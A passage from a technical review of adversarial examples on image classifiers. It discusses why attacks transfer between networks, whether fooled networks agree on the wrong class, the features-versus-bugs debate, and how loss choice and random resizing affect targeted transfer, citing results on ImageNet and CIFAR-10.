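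Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, attacked four ImageNet networks on 10,000 pictures and recorded how far the true class fell in the attacked network's ranking. DeepFool and CW nearly always swapped the first and second classes, and DeepFool never pushed the true class below third place. PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 10 levels out of 255, pushed it much further down. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as the true class falls, PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83 depending on the network, while DeepFool and CW scored 0.02. These results concern the attacked network itself, but they suggest that a PGD example that uses its whole budget may end up in a different class from one saved at the boundary.

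*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* also grouped the classes with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. The table shows how often an adversarial example made from an image in one group was classified as another class in the same group. The guessing rate assumes a uniform choice among the 999 wrong classes.

| Group of the original picture | Classes in group | Same group, by guessing | Same group, observed | In the receiving network's clean top five |
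|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 4.2% | 58.6% | 80.0% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 0.3% | 15.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

The canine figure is the highest of the six partly because the group is so large. Relative to random guessing, cat images stay within their group much more often than dog images do.

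Unlike examples from the other groups, those from "mechanism" were hardly ever classified as another mechanism, presumably because the group collects objects that work in related ways but look different. Yet 63.8% of them were assigned to one of the five classes that the receiving network ranked highest for the clean picture. That ranking therefore predicts the wrong class even where the WordNet group does not.

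### Two reasons for agreeing on a wrong class

These figures support the explanation that two networks can make the same mistake without sharing a response to the perturbation. Suppose two networks label a clean picture "husky" and both rank "malamute" second. An attack that only weakens the evidence for "husky" will make both predict "malamute". Alternatively, the perturbation may contain malamute features that both networks respond to.

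The strongest evidence for the runner-up explanation comes from Ozbulak and colleagues, who chose their targets at random. A random target is one of a network's four highest-ranked wrong classes only 0.4% of the time, but the receiving network classified 71.1% of the examples as one of those four. In most cases, then, its prediction depended on how it already ranked the classes for the original image rather than on the attack's target.

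Ozbulak and colleagues also tried uniform noise, Gaussian noise and contrast changes within the same L-infinity limit. At least one of these fooled at least one network on 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures, although none was designed to resemble any class. Pictures transferred more often when the second-highest probability was close to the highest. The ratio of those two probabilities had a correlation with the number of successful transfers of 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. A simpler measure of uncertainty, one minus the highest probability, gave correlations of 0.61, 0.57 and 0.43, so the results do not show that a single strong rival class is what matters.

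None of these results measures agreement between two networks. The top-five figure describes only the receiving network, and two networks can each predict a class from their own top five and still predict different classes.

The aircraft results fit both explanations. Agreement was high under untargeted attacks and fell to 6–10% when the targets were random. Under the runner-up explanation, agreement should fall because a random target is seldom the runner-up. The fall could also occur because adding convincing features of a distant class takes a larger change than the budget allows.

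Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, found that classes distant in meaning from the true one are somewhat harder to reach, even on the attacked network. They ran FGSM, PGD, MIM and two other attacks on three ImageNet networks, targeting either the class most similar in meaning to the true one or the least similar. On average, the attacks produced the target class 46% to 56% of the time when it was the most similar and 39% to 44% when it was the least similar, depending on the similarity measure. The predicted class changed about equally often in both conditions, so a distant target mainly affected which wrong class the networks predicted.

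The two explanations are especially hard to separate for untargeted attacks. These attacks favour the class that the source network ranks second, so the perturbation may well contain features of a class that the receiving network already ranked second before the attack.

### A control for the runner-up explanation

To separate the explanations, we need each network's second-ranked class on the clean picture as well as its wrong answer under attack. The first step is to take all the pictures that fool both networks and compare how often the networks' wrong answers match with how often their second-ranked classes on the clean pictures match. These overall rates are not enough, as an invented example with 100 pictures shows.

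| | Same wrong class under attack | Different wrong classes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same clean runner-up | 45 | 5 |
| Different clean runner-ups | 15 | 35 |

The networks predict the same wrong class on 60 pictures under attack, and their runner-up classes match on 50 clean pictures. Although the attack adds only 10 points of agreement, it may still influence which wrong class is predicted. On 15 pictures, the networks predicted the same wrong class under attack even though their clean runner-ups differed. If the receiving network switched away from its own runner-up in most of those 15 cases, the perturbation must have influenced which wrong class it predicted. If the source network switched instead, these cases show no such influence.

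The 45 pictures with a shared runner-up and a shared mistake remain ambiguous. Attacking each picture several times, with the same budget but a different target each time, could resolve them. If the receiving network's prediction changes with the target, the perturbation carries features of the target class. If the network predicts its runner-up every time, the perturbation has probably only weakened the true class. Random noise of the same length would be a further comparison, although it would fool the networks much less often.

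Neither Waseda and colleagues nor *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* reports such a comparison. The first step would need no new attacks, because both studies had already checked whether their networks classified the clean pictures correctly.

### Should mistaking one dog breed for another count?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines success by the attacker's goal. Someone attacking a malware detector wants it to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains little from the reverse error. By this standard, getting a network to label a husky "malamute" succeeds if the attacker wants any error, but not if the attacker wants the network not to recognize a dog.

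Mopuri and colleagues object to counting every changed label equally. They argue that confusing two breeds is far less serious in practice than misreading a stop sign, although they accept that a robust network should make neither error. Other researchers have built this distinction into their methods. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups and prevents the attack from choosing a label in the true class's group. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) grades each error by the distance between the true and predicted classes in a tree of labels.

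Errors within the canine group account for 45,089 of the 289,244 transferred ImageNet examples, or 15.6%. Dog pictures also yielded more transferred examples than other pictures, about 21 each compared with 14. A dataset with many breeds therefore probably makes attacks look more transferable than one without them.

Excluding every error that landed in the receiving network's top five would remove 71.1% of errors, but this would be a poor test of harmlessness because, as the mechanism examples show, a highly ranked class can be unrelated in meaning. Mopuri and colleagues give a similar case, in which DeepFool made GoogLeNet label a mixing bowl "eggnog". A drink is far from a bowl in WordNet, but photographs of eggnog usually show it in a bowl-like container. WordNet distance and visual similarity can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same error.

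There is a good case for counting breed confusions in research on transfer, because all seven networks recognised the original breed and the perturbation made at least one of them wrong. The case is weaker when noise of the same size has the same effect, since the picture was then easy to misclassify without an attack. Studies can also count breed confusions but report them separately from other errors.

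Separating errors within a group of similar classes from errors across groups can also change how a defence is assessed. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked a ResNet-18 trained to resist adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Attacks from one animal class to another, or from one vehicle class to another, could still succeed, but the success rate fell almost to zero for some pairs of an animal class and a vehicle class.

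## Do shared features explain same and different mistakes?

When an adversarial example makes two networks label a cat "dog", the perturbation may contain a feature that both have learned to associate with dogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of this explanation and supports it with an experiment. Waseda and colleagues extended the explanation to cases where the two networks give different wrong answers.

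### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows:

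$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct class on unaltered images, but a small adversarial change to the image can make that feature indicate a wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using such features.

If attacks work by reversing these features, a cat picture that a network labels "dog" should contain real evidence of a dog, in a form people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in four steps:

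1. Train an ordinary network (a ResNet-50).
2. For each training picture, draw a random target class and perturb the picture so that the network predicts it.
3. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures alone, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In the new training set, the pictures labelled "dog" show trucks, frogs and ships, so the labels look wrong to a person. All these pictures have in common is a perturbation that made the first network predict "dog". The new network trained on them was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. If the perturbations were specific to the first network, the new network would have been right about 10% of the time.

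With random targets, a perturbation may slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class, and Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy this way. A second version of the experiment prevents this gain by giving each class a fixed target, so that, for example, every cat gets the label "deer". A network that relied on visible shapes would then label real cats "deer" and be wrong almost every time. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets.

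Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-target version with an L2 budget of 2.5. The new network gave the correct label for 33.2% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, for 27.3%. It had evidently learned the correct labels from the perturbations and the shifted labels from the visible objects. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the visible objects had more influence, and the network gave the shifted label for 40.4% of pictures and the correct label for 23.7%.

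*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment in the online journal Distill, asks whether this is just distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. The first network determined every perturbation, so the relabelled pictures may be a record of how it behaves. Ilyas and colleagues reply that new networks with other designs also learn from the pictures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It can only be copying the first network's features, which is what they claim happens. The reply is convincing, but it leaves open whether those features are useful in general or only to networks trained in a similar way.

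Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain transfer, arguing that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so reversing those features fools all of them. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the trend fits their explanation.

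Shared features easily explain why networks make the same mistake. If a cat picture contains hidden dog features, every network that uses those features should label it a dog. This does not explain why a second network would label it a frog.

### Evidence of two classes in one picture

Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbed picture can contain non-robust features of several wrong classes at once. For example, if one network relies more on dog features and another more on frog features, they will assign the same picture to different wrong classes.

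To test this, they attacked two networks together, with a separate random target for each. The attack minimises the sum of the two losses,

$$J_1(x', t_1) + J_2(x', t_2),$$

using 100 steps of PGD under an L2 bound. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1.0, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 both predicted their own targets for 95.4% of the pictures. The attack also separated two ResNet-18s trained from the same initial weights, with 92.0% joint success. On STL-10, with a budget of 5.0, joint success was at least 99% for all three pairs tested. It was lower on Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 2.0, ranging from 46% for two fully connected networks to 93% for two convolutional ones.

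Waseda and colleagues then made two training sets from the same pictures, one labelled with the first network's targets and the other with the second network's. Because the targets were random, one target gives almost no information about the other. New networks can learn from both sets only if the pictures contain evidence of both classes. The full CIFAR-10 results are in their supplement. The last two columns show each new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

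| Networks attacked | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's targets | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's targets | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s, same initial weights | First network's targets | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s, same initial weights | Second network's targets | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s, same initial weights | First network's targets | 63.5% | 68.8% |
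| Two VGG-16s, same initial weights | Second network's targets | 11.0% | 73.1% |

Ten of the twelve accuracies are above 50%, so in most cases the pictures contained learnable evidence of both classes. The Fashion-MNIST results range from 62% to 83%, and the STL-10 results from 19% to 57%.

Waseda and colleagues describe all the accuracies in their main table as higher than chance, including the 10.2%. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so 10.2% is indistinguishable from the 10% expected from guessing. The 11.0%, which appears only in the supplement, is about three standard errors above chance, but a network with 11.0% accuracy has still learned almost nothing.

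In both of these cases, a new ResNet-18 was learning from a VGG-16's targets. The pictures contained evidence of those targets, because a new VGG-16 trained on the same pictures and labels reached 71.0% and 73.1%, the two highest figures in the table. A ResNet-18 can sometimes use a VGG-16's features, since it reached 63.5% with the other VGG-16's targets. In the two cases here, the ResNet-18 may have memorised the training pictures instead of learning a general pattern, or its training may have failed. Waseda and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, batch size and data augmentation, which makes failed training less likely. Repeating the training several times from different initial weights would show whether the gap reflects a stable difference between the two designs.

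### Ordinary different mistakes need a separate test

The two-class attack used both networks' gradients and explicitly pushed towards two classes, so it isn't very surprising that the pictures contained evidence of both. An ordinary transfer attack uses only the source network and has at most one target class. If it changes a picture of a cat to make it look like "dog" to the source network, and the receiving network classifies it as "frog", the perturbation may contain frog features, or it may only have weakened the evidence for "cat", so that the receiving network's second-highest-scoring class became its highest.

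The experiment shows that a small perturbation can contain features of two classes, and that two networks can respond to them differently. It doesn't show how often this causes different mistakes under ordinary attacks. Waseda and colleagues accept that some same and different mistakes may have another cause.

The relabelling method could test this directly. Researchers would make ordinary adversarial examples on ResNet-18, keep only those that VGG-16 and ResNet-18 assign to different wrong classes, relabel them with the classes VGG-16 predicted, and train a new network on them. If the perturbations contain features of those classes, the new network should classify unmodified pictures better than chance.

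Targeted PGD produced only 250 different mistakes from 5,000 pictures. At that rate, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would yield about 2,500, though attacking each picture with several targets would provide more.

The test would also need a control, because a clean picture may already contain some evidence of a frog, which could be why VGG-16 predicted "frog". Training a second network on the unperturbed versions of the same pictures, with the same labels, would show how much this contributes. Only the first network's advantage over the second would come from the perturbations.

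### A linear example

A calculation in the supplement shows how two accurate classifiers can react in opposite ways to the same perturbation. It uses two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $d = 1000$ weak features. Each feature equals $\eta y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta = 0.11$. A single feature predicts the class correctly only about 54% of the time, but all 1000 together are very reliable.

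Classifier A gives the features weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1000. Classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Each predicts the sign of its weighted sum.

For an input with $y = +1$, A's sum has a mean of $0.11 \times 500{,}500 = 55{,}055$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 1000^2} \approx 18{,}271$. The mean is 3.01 standard deviations above zero, so A is right about 99.9% of the time, and by symmetry B is too.

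Now subtract $2\eta y$, a change of 0.22 in size, from each of the first 500 features. Those features then point to the wrong class as strongly as they used to point to the right one. A gives them a total weight of 125,250 and gives the unchanged half 375,250, so its mean is now

$$\frac{0.11 \times (375{,}250 - 125{,}250)}{18{,}271} \approx 1.51$$

standard deviations above zero. A is still right about 93% of the time. B gives the altered half the larger weights, so its mean is 1.51 standard deviations below zero and it is right about 7% of the time.

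With only two classes, one classifier is fooled and the other isn't, so they don't make different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues note that the argument extends to more classes. Suppose a perturbation turned the first 500 features into evidence for "dog" and the other 500 into equally strong evidence for "frog". A puts three times as much weight on the second half and would predict "frog", while B would predict "dog".

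Like the two-class attack, this perturbation was designed to separate the two classifiers. An ordinary attack on B separates them less, because the classifiers share enough features for it to partly transfer to A. The designed perturbation has an L2 length of $0.22 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 4.9$. An FGM step of that length along B's gradient would change all 1,000 features in proportion to B's weights, and B would be right only 3% of the time. The cosine between their weights is 0.50, so the same step would reduce A's margin half as much as B's. A would be right 71% of the time, compared with 93% under the designed perturbation.

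### Two source networks on CIFAR-10

If networks make different mistakes because they use some features differently, a perturbation that contains only features several networks use should cause fewer different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues tested this with an ensemble attack, the approach that made targeted examples transfer on ImageNet. They added DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18 as a source and tested the examples on VGG-16. The first column repeats the counts from the earlier run of ten-step targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0. The ensemble attack used the same settings, pictures and random targets.

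| | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |
| Different mistakes as a share of examples that fooled ResNet-18 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Different mistakes as a share of examples that fooled both | 37% | 20% |

Waseda and colleagues' different-mistake ratio rose from 5.5% to 7.2%, so different mistakes became more common by that measure. They conclude that different mistakes decreased because the raw count fell from 250 to 216, but a drop that small could be chance. The ensemble attack also fooled ResNet-18 on a third fewer pictures, which left fewer that could count as mistakes of either kind.

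The last row more closely measures whether VGG-16 chooses the same wrong class when it errs. Different mistakes fell from 37% to 20% of those cases, as predicted. The number of same mistakes nearly doubled even though fewer pictures were counted, so the loss of pictures cannot explain the increase.

The result does not show that the shared part of a perturbation consists of useful features of the data. Any explanation that divides a perturbation into a part common to many networks and a part specific to one would predict the same change. Wu and colleagues, for example, found such a split in gradients without assuming anything about features.

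Waseda and colleagues suggest that the ensemble attack failed on ResNet-18 more often because it no longer used features that only ResNet-18 relies on. Running too few steps is probably a large part of the reason. Their two-class attack had the same L2 budget but ran for 100 steps instead of ten, and it succeeded on both networks for over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures, even though pushing two networks towards different targets should be harder.

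### Adversarial examples without learnable features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not contain features that other networks can use. The method adds a second term to the usual targeted loss:

$$J(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_i(x', y).$$

The first term pushes the source network towards the target class $t$, while the second keeps ten other networks predicting the true class $y$. All eleven were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and Nakkiran tested the examples on another ResNet-18 that was not used to make them.

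With an L2 budget of 2.5, ordinary PGD examples made the new network predict the target class 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran's examples did so only 1.7% of the time, although they still succeeded on the source network 99.3% of the time. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the rates on the new network were 52.1% for PGD and 0.8% for Nakkiran's examples. These rates count only the target class, so they don't measure how often the new network made a different mistake.

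The new examples also failed the relabelling test. With fixed targets and the L2 budget, a network trained on them gave the correct label for 2.8% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 70.8%. It had learned to recognise the visible objects but give them the wrong labels. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this with their own similar examples, which gave accuracies of 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones.

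Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs", meaning faults in one particular network that don't reflect anything in the data. In a reply, Ilyas and colleagues agree that bugs exist, and they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They add that these examples support their explanation of transfer, because the examples no longer transfer and also no longer work as training data for a new network. The argument is reasonable, but the second term in the loss may suppress both properties at once, so losing them together is weaker evidence than it looks.

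Nakkiran had to search for bugs deliberately. Crawford and colleagues tested how often an ordinary attack produces them by training four more networks with the same design as the attacked one but different initial weights. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved when the adversarial example replaced the original picture, then divided this by the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes concerned. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affected the other networks, and a score of 1 means it changed their output as much as a real change of class would.

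For targeted PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful examples that scored below 0.1 fell steeply as the L-infinity budget grew:

| L-infinity budget | Examples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Waseda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget allows a root-mean-square change of 4.6/255, which is between the second and third rows of the table. A substantial minority of their examples may therefore have been bugs, but the attacks and networks differ too much for a precise estimate.

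The score defines a bug by its failure to affect other networks, so calling an example a bug doesn't explain that failure. Crawford and colleagues provide separate evidence that the two kinds of example differ. They made both kinds with a budget of 16/255, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The attacked network still predicted the target class for 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, but for only 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method. It went back to the true class for 85.7% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, so these evidently depend on very precise pixel values.

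A perturbation that is purely a bug should usually fail to fool the receiving network. When that network does err, it should predict a class it already favoured, regardless of the attack's target. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuous spectrum, so most real perturbations are probably mixtures of the two. The feature part of a mixture would move both networks' predictions towards the target, but the bug part would move only the source network's prediction the rest of the way. The receiving network could then predict a third class even if the perturbation contains no features of that class.

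Crawford and colleagues' score cannot test this prediction because it measures how far the other networks' outputs moved, not which class they moved towards. If the source predicts "dog" and the other four all predict "frog", the example still gets a high score.

### Features that depend on the training method

A feature that helps a network learn from labelled pictures might be useless for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) by training networks in other ways, using pictures from a second method that Ilyas and colleagues devised to separate the two kinds of feature.

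That method starts from an unrelated picture or noise and adjusts it until a trained network's last internal layer responds to it as it does to the original. The new picture should contain mainly non-robust features of the original if the network was trained in the ordinary way, and mainly robust ones if it was trained adversarially.

Li and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of picture, with labels and with three methods that need none. The first of these, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues then fitted a simple linear classifier to the features each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached when trained on ordinary pictures.

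On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79% of its usual accuracy with robust features but only 43% with non-robust ones. The worst of the four training methods kept 31% with non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method. They also report that adversarial examples made on a network trained by one method hardly transfer to networks trained by another.

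Crawford and colleagues found that robust features were less robust than Ilyas and colleagues had suggested. They trained a network normally on the images with robust features. Under an attack with an L-infinity budget of 3/255, it kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features reappearing during training.

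Shared features could still explain why networks make the same mistakes, because Waseda and colleagues' networks all learned from labels and could all have picked up the same shortcuts. But the explanation applies only to networks trained in similar ways. Under Li and colleagues' account, an attack should usually fail to fool a network trained by another method, and any errors that network makes should have little to do with the attack's target. The account doesn't separately explain why two networks trained on the same labels would choose different wrong classes.

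*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur as part of larger, recognisable ones. A perturbation towards "dog" might then add fragments of texture that usually accompany fur. Two networks should make the same mistake if they respond to the same fragments, and could make different mistakes if they respond to fragments of different classes. This fits Waseda and colleagues' hypothesis well, and would explain why invisible features are useful.

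### Interference between features

More recent work attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, so activating one partly activates others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attack exploits these overlaps by slightly activating many features whose combined effect on the attacked feature is large. They explain the relabelling result similarly, arguing that a new network can learn from the perturbations because these contain overlapping combinations of useful features.

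Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, to count the features active in the last stage. The count averaged 126 for clean pictures, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples. The PGD figure fits the theory, but the FGSM figure gives it little support. They also note that they cannot directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they cannot say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

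Stevinson and colleagues make the most specific prediction about wrong classes. Their formula, described earlier, uses the class directions in a network's last layer to predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the one the attack produces. They tested it on vision transformers by comparing the predicted changes with those caused by PGD perturbations. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

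The prediction worked well only when the last layer was very narrow. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.33. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in that layer, so on ten-class datasets this mechanism may explain little about which third class gains. Strong weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, can have a similar effect to a narrow layer. In a transformer without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

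Stevinson and colleagues also prove that, in their linear model, two networks whose class directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack directions. Such networks should tend to make the same mistake, even when the predicted class is not the attack's target. Networks with different arrangements of class directions would favour different third classes, so their mistakes would differ more often. The vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points developed similar arrangements, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the layer's width. This could explain why separately trained networks so often agree.

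Stevinson and colleagues found one exception. A transformer trained on millions of ImageNet pictures and then adapted to CIFAR-10 reached nearly 100% accuracy. Its class directions were about evenly spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. The researchers suggest that the usual arrangement reflects which classes a network tends to confuse, and that these networks rarely confused any.

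These adapted networks could be used to compare the two explanations directly. They share a design, a starting point and their training pictures, so they probably also share most of their non-robust features, which would lead them to make the same mistakes often. If the interference account is right, attacks on them will raise different third classes in different runs. Two of these networks should then agree on a wrong class less often than two trained on CIFAR-10 alone when an attack misses its target. Nobody appears to have counted same and different mistakes between such networks.

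## How targeted success depends on the class

In 2017, targeted ImageNet examples almost never produced their chosen class on a second network, and for several years researchers considered such transfer extremely difficult. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argued that this was partly because most studies had stopped their attacks after 20 steps or fewer. Untargeted attacks come close to their best transfer rate within 20 steps, but targeted attacks keep improving for much longer.

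### More steps and random resizing

Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, using the target class that the dataset assigns to each picture. Their attack adds random resizing and translation to MI-FGSM. Random resizing scales the picture by a random amount and pads it before each gradient calculation. Translation smooths the gradient to approximate averaging it over shifted copies of the picture.

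The table shows target hit rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps of the attack, with the usual cross-entropy loss and with a "logit loss". The logit loss uses only the target class's logit, which is its score before the network converts it to a probability.

| Source and receiving network | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9%, 39.4%, 42.6% | 29.3%, 63.3%, 72.5% |
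| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3%, 27.3%, 30.4% | 24.0%, 55.7%, 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4%, 3.8%, 4.1% | 3.0%, 7.2%, 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7%, 0.4%, 0.6% | 3.3%, 8.7%, 11.2% |

Stopping early can also change which attack looks better. When the source ensemble included networks related to the receiving network, the Po+Trip loss averaged 56.8% targeted success after 20 steps, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 steps, cross-entropy was ahead, 87.7% to 84.4%.

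But the step limit cannot be the main reason for the 2017 failures. Liu and colleagues' optimisation-based attack computed 100 gradients and changed the images more, yet it hit the target on VGG-16 at most 2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack from ResNet-50 reached 17.3% on VGG-16 after 20 steps. Liu and colleagues chose targets far in meaning from the true classes, which must account for some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from random resizing.

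When Zhao and colleagues tried momentum, translation and random resizing separately, only random resizing substantially improved targeted transfer. The other two hardly helped, and combining all three worked best. In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), MI-FGSM, which uses momentum alone, was tested with random targets on twelve pairs of ImageNet networks. It produced the target class for 0.3% to 4.0% of 5,000 pictures, depending on the pair.

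Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each technique affects the gradient. Momentum steadies the direction of the attack, but it only combines the source network's gradients for nearly identical pictures. If those gradients point towards something that only the source network associates with the target class, their running sum does too. Random resizing alters the picture before each gradient is computed, which favours changes that raise the target's score at many sizes and positions. Such changes are more likely to work on another network.

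Position matters because different networks' scores for the same target depend on different parts of the picture. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mapped which parts of an adversarial picture most affected each network's score for the target. On average, the area that mattered to VGG-16, the source, covered 38% of the area that mattered to ResNet-50. When the attack was changed to aim separately at many blocks of the picture, the overlap rose to 65%, and the hit rate from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 rose from 0.3% to 16.4% with cross-entropy. For the true class, these areas tend to coincide across networks, which may be one reason misclassification transfers more easily than a chosen class.

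These results suggest that a stronger targeted attack might have produced a larger share of same mistakes in Waseda and colleagues' experiments, especially on the aircraft pictures, where that share was only 6%. Their targeted PGD took ten steps and did not use random resizing.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

For a target class $t$, the cross-entropy loss and its derivative with respect to the target's score are

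$$J(x,t) = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_c e^{z_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}} = p_t - 1.$$

When the source network gives the target a probability of 1%, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit $z_t$ is −0.99. At a probability of 99.9%, it is only −0.001, and further steps barely reduce the loss. The logit loss is $-z_t$, so its derivative stays at −1 whatever the probability. The attack therefore keeps raising the target's logit, which improves the chance that another network will also classify the example as the target.

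The shrinking derivative cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks in these experiments discard the gradient's size. The pixel gradient given earlier, rearranged for a target class, shows what is left:

$$\nabla_x J(x,t) = (1-p_t)\Big(\sum_{c \ne t} q_c\,\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_t\Big), \qquad q_c = \frac{p_c}{1-p_t}.$$

Taking the gradient's sign, or dividing by its length in the L2 attacks, removes the factor $1-p_t$, but the gradients of the two losses still point in different directions. The logit loss only raises the target's logit, while cross-entropy also uses part of each step to lower the logits of the wrong classes that the source network currently ranks highest after the target. Another network may rank different classes there.

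Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, improved cross-entropy by dividing every class score by 5 before computing the probabilities, which spreads the weights $q_c$ over more rivals. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, this raised the hit rate after 300 steps from 42.7% to 77.8%, compared with 71.8% for the logit loss. Dividing by 100 gave 72.3%, which fits their calculation that, with a very large divisor, the rivals' contributions nearly cancel and cross-entropy pushes in almost the same direction as the logit loss. They themselves emphasise the target's lead over the other classes, which stops growing after the first few steps under ordinary cross-entropy but continues to grow after the division.

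The choice of loss can affect which wrong label a model gives without affecting how often it errs. Zhao and colleagues made targeted examples on four networks together and submitted 100 of them to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels. With either loss, the true label was missing for 51 pictures. The target appeared for 18 pictures with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. The sample is small, but the result fits Mao and colleagues' finding that a larger lead in score often did not improve untargeted transfer to such services.

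### From the second-ranked class to the last

Zhao and colleagues also varied how highly a network, presumably the source, ranked the target class on the clean image, from second place to last. Weng and colleagues later repeated the experiment with attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, using the same six ranks, budget and three techniques.

| Target's rank on the clean picture | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1000th |
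|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, original | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |
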